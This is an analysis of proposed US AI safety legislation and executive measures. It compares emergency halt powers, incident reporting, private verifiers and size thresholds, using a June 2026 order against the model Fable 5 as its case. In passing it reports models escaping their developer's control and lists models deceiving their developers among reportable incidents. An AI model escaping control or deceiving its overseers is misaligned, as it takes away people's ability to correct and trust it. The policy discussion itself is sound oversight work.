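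The MONITOR Act would require every advanced model to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A legal requirement would at least apply to everyone, but officials could still favour a company by approving its models faster. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, and wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require all of them to have monitors.

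The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let officials require limits on how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power to halt a model as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would receive that power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without the standards meant to guide them, as they could in June 2026.

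The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. An emergency order could apply to a model's development, release or internal use. It would have to identify the conduct that creates the risk, state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. A final order would also need a written account of the facts and reasons. If the department had published relevant testing methods, it would have to apply them first. Officials could also restrict only certain users or uses, so under this procedure they might have stopped Fable 5 from reviewing code without closing it to everyone. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick explained neither the danger nor what would end the controls.

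These requirements would make an order easier to challenge, but the Secretary would not have to compare the model with its rivals, so an order could meet every requirement and still single out one company. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice.

The July text also leaves open whether a rival's similar ability counts in a developer's favour. Anthropic's main defence in June depended on this question. The text's definition of catastrophic risk covers "not publicly available" help with weapons, which might exclude anything a public model like GPT-5.5 already offers. But it separately excludes information that people can find in a source other than an AI model, which suggests that a rival model's answers do not count as publicly available.

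Private verifiers could create new inequalities. Each organisation applying for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and each developer would hire its own verifier, so two rivals with similar models could face different tests. Federal minimum requirements would limit the differences. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which covers an earlier draft, argues that private organisations adapt faster than a federal regulator. State attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". That would make it harder for an administration to protect a favoured company from penalties. It would not make it harder to spare the company an emergency order, because only the Commerce Secretary could issue one.

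### Judges and Congress as checks

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would limit when the government can block a model's release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, says the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release.

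Under such a law, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge in June that a bypass used mainly to find and repair known flaws threatened a disaster on that scale, and the public evidence would not have been enough. That burden of proof would have protected Anthropic from a hasty order, but it would also protect a company whose model really was dangerous while officials gathered proof. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and suspects that the company put its business interests first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

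The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but officials would have to disclose the restriction, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. These limits would apply whatever legal authority officials used. If Congress wrote a careful procedure for emergency orders but left export-control law alone, the Commerce Department could avoid the procedure by sending another private letter.

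### Duties to report, and protection for companies that do

A reporting duty that covers every developer reduces the advantage of keeping quiet. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, any developer of a frontier model would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Large developers would also have to summarise the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so they could not avoid reporting by keeping a model in-house.

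The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that concealed an incident for 300 days could therefore owe $300 million. In the simple model of disclosure, a penalty of that size was enough to make the developer disclose.

The duty would probably have covered OpenAI's escaped models in July but not Amazon's finding about Fable 5. An incident means stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. A narrow jailbreak that has hurt nobody fits none of these, so developers would still have little legal reason to tell officials about the kind of fault that led to the June order.

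The bill protects companies that report mainly by keeping the information confidential. Only officials who need an incident report could see it, and verifiers' assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Licensed verifiers would also get immunity from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. The bill would not reduce penalties for developers who promptly report a fault, although the Environmental Protection Agency's experience suggests that such leniency encourages disclosure.

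A government can waive fines for faults that a company reports and repairs promptly, but it cannot promise to leave a dangerous model on sale in return for the report. It can also run the same test on comparable models before it restricts the company that reported the danger, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The FRONTIER Act would let officials do this by ordering an extra assessment of any very large developer at any time. A company could then report a fault without giving its rivals an advantage, and officials would learn whether the rivals had the same fault.

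### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September relies on promises instead of law. In early December the administration's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams by the same date. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

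The six signatories therefore have the same deadlines, but the Accord does not legally bind any of them. They are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards appear, so the first audits may measure different things. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models but are not signatories.

Since no law sets a penalty for missing the deadline, any consequence would depend on officials. They could overlook a delay at one company and use the same delay at another to justify a restriction. In July the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau made a similar threat against companies that ignored the voluntary review process. The audits could still make unequal treatment easier to detect if the auditors used the same method and published their findings. But the audits concern the companies' internal controls, so they would not settle when the government may take a model off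 the market.

### Gaming and secrecy

Officials have reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could make the tests easier to game and could help attackers. But they can still publish the procedure and their reasons for each decision. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to companies' reports. A developer could remove sensitive details from the public version but would have to justify each redaction and give the government the full text.

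Keeping the standards secret does not stop the companies that know them from gaming them. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objects that only a handful of large developers will learn the standards in the August framework. Those companies also have the most money to spend on passing a test without making their models safer.

### Large and small developers

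Uniform rules can favour large companies, because a start-up has less money to pay for lawyers and audits or to cover a month's delay. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who co-sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill covers only a handful of companies and increases their duties with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Continuous outside verification would apply only to developers that had, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Annual audits would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending.

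This protects small companies but makes the treatment of models somewhat less equal. A developer with $4 billion in revenue could release a model as capable as Mythos without continuous verification, while a richer rival with the same model would need it. The smaller company would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. The July text also lets officials raise the size and computing thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold and no longer be covered by the bill.

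### Open-weight and foreign models

No American rule can treat a downloaded Chinese model exactly like a hosted American one. But a rule could cover American open-weight models, which the August framework does not. The FRONTIER Act defines frontier models by computing power, whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and would treat publishing them as a change that can require a new risk assessment. An emergency order would normally extend to modified versions of the model. It could also bind an American company that knew of the order and helped the developer distribute the model, but not someone who had downloaded the weights and ran them independently.

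The Stimson Center opposes such restrictions because researchers and poorer countries benefit from open models, and because American limits could push foreign customers towards Chinese ones. These are good reasons to keep any restriction narrow, but they do not justify different rules for two American developers of similar hosted models.

### Emergencies

Officials who learn that attackers are using a model against hospitals cannot wait for a public consultation. The FRONTIER Act therefore allows provisional orders that take effect as soon as the company receives them, before the Secretary has made a final finding. A separate House bill would let regulators match their response to the threat by reducing a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending it or shutting it down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. In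 June, reducing Fable 5's capabilities might have met officials' immediate concern without disconnecting every customer.

To act quickly, officials also need staff who can assess the danger quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says the bill does little to establish the office that would carry it out. Without enough technical staff, officials would again depend on whichever company called them first and could not promptly check whether its competitors' models had the same fault.
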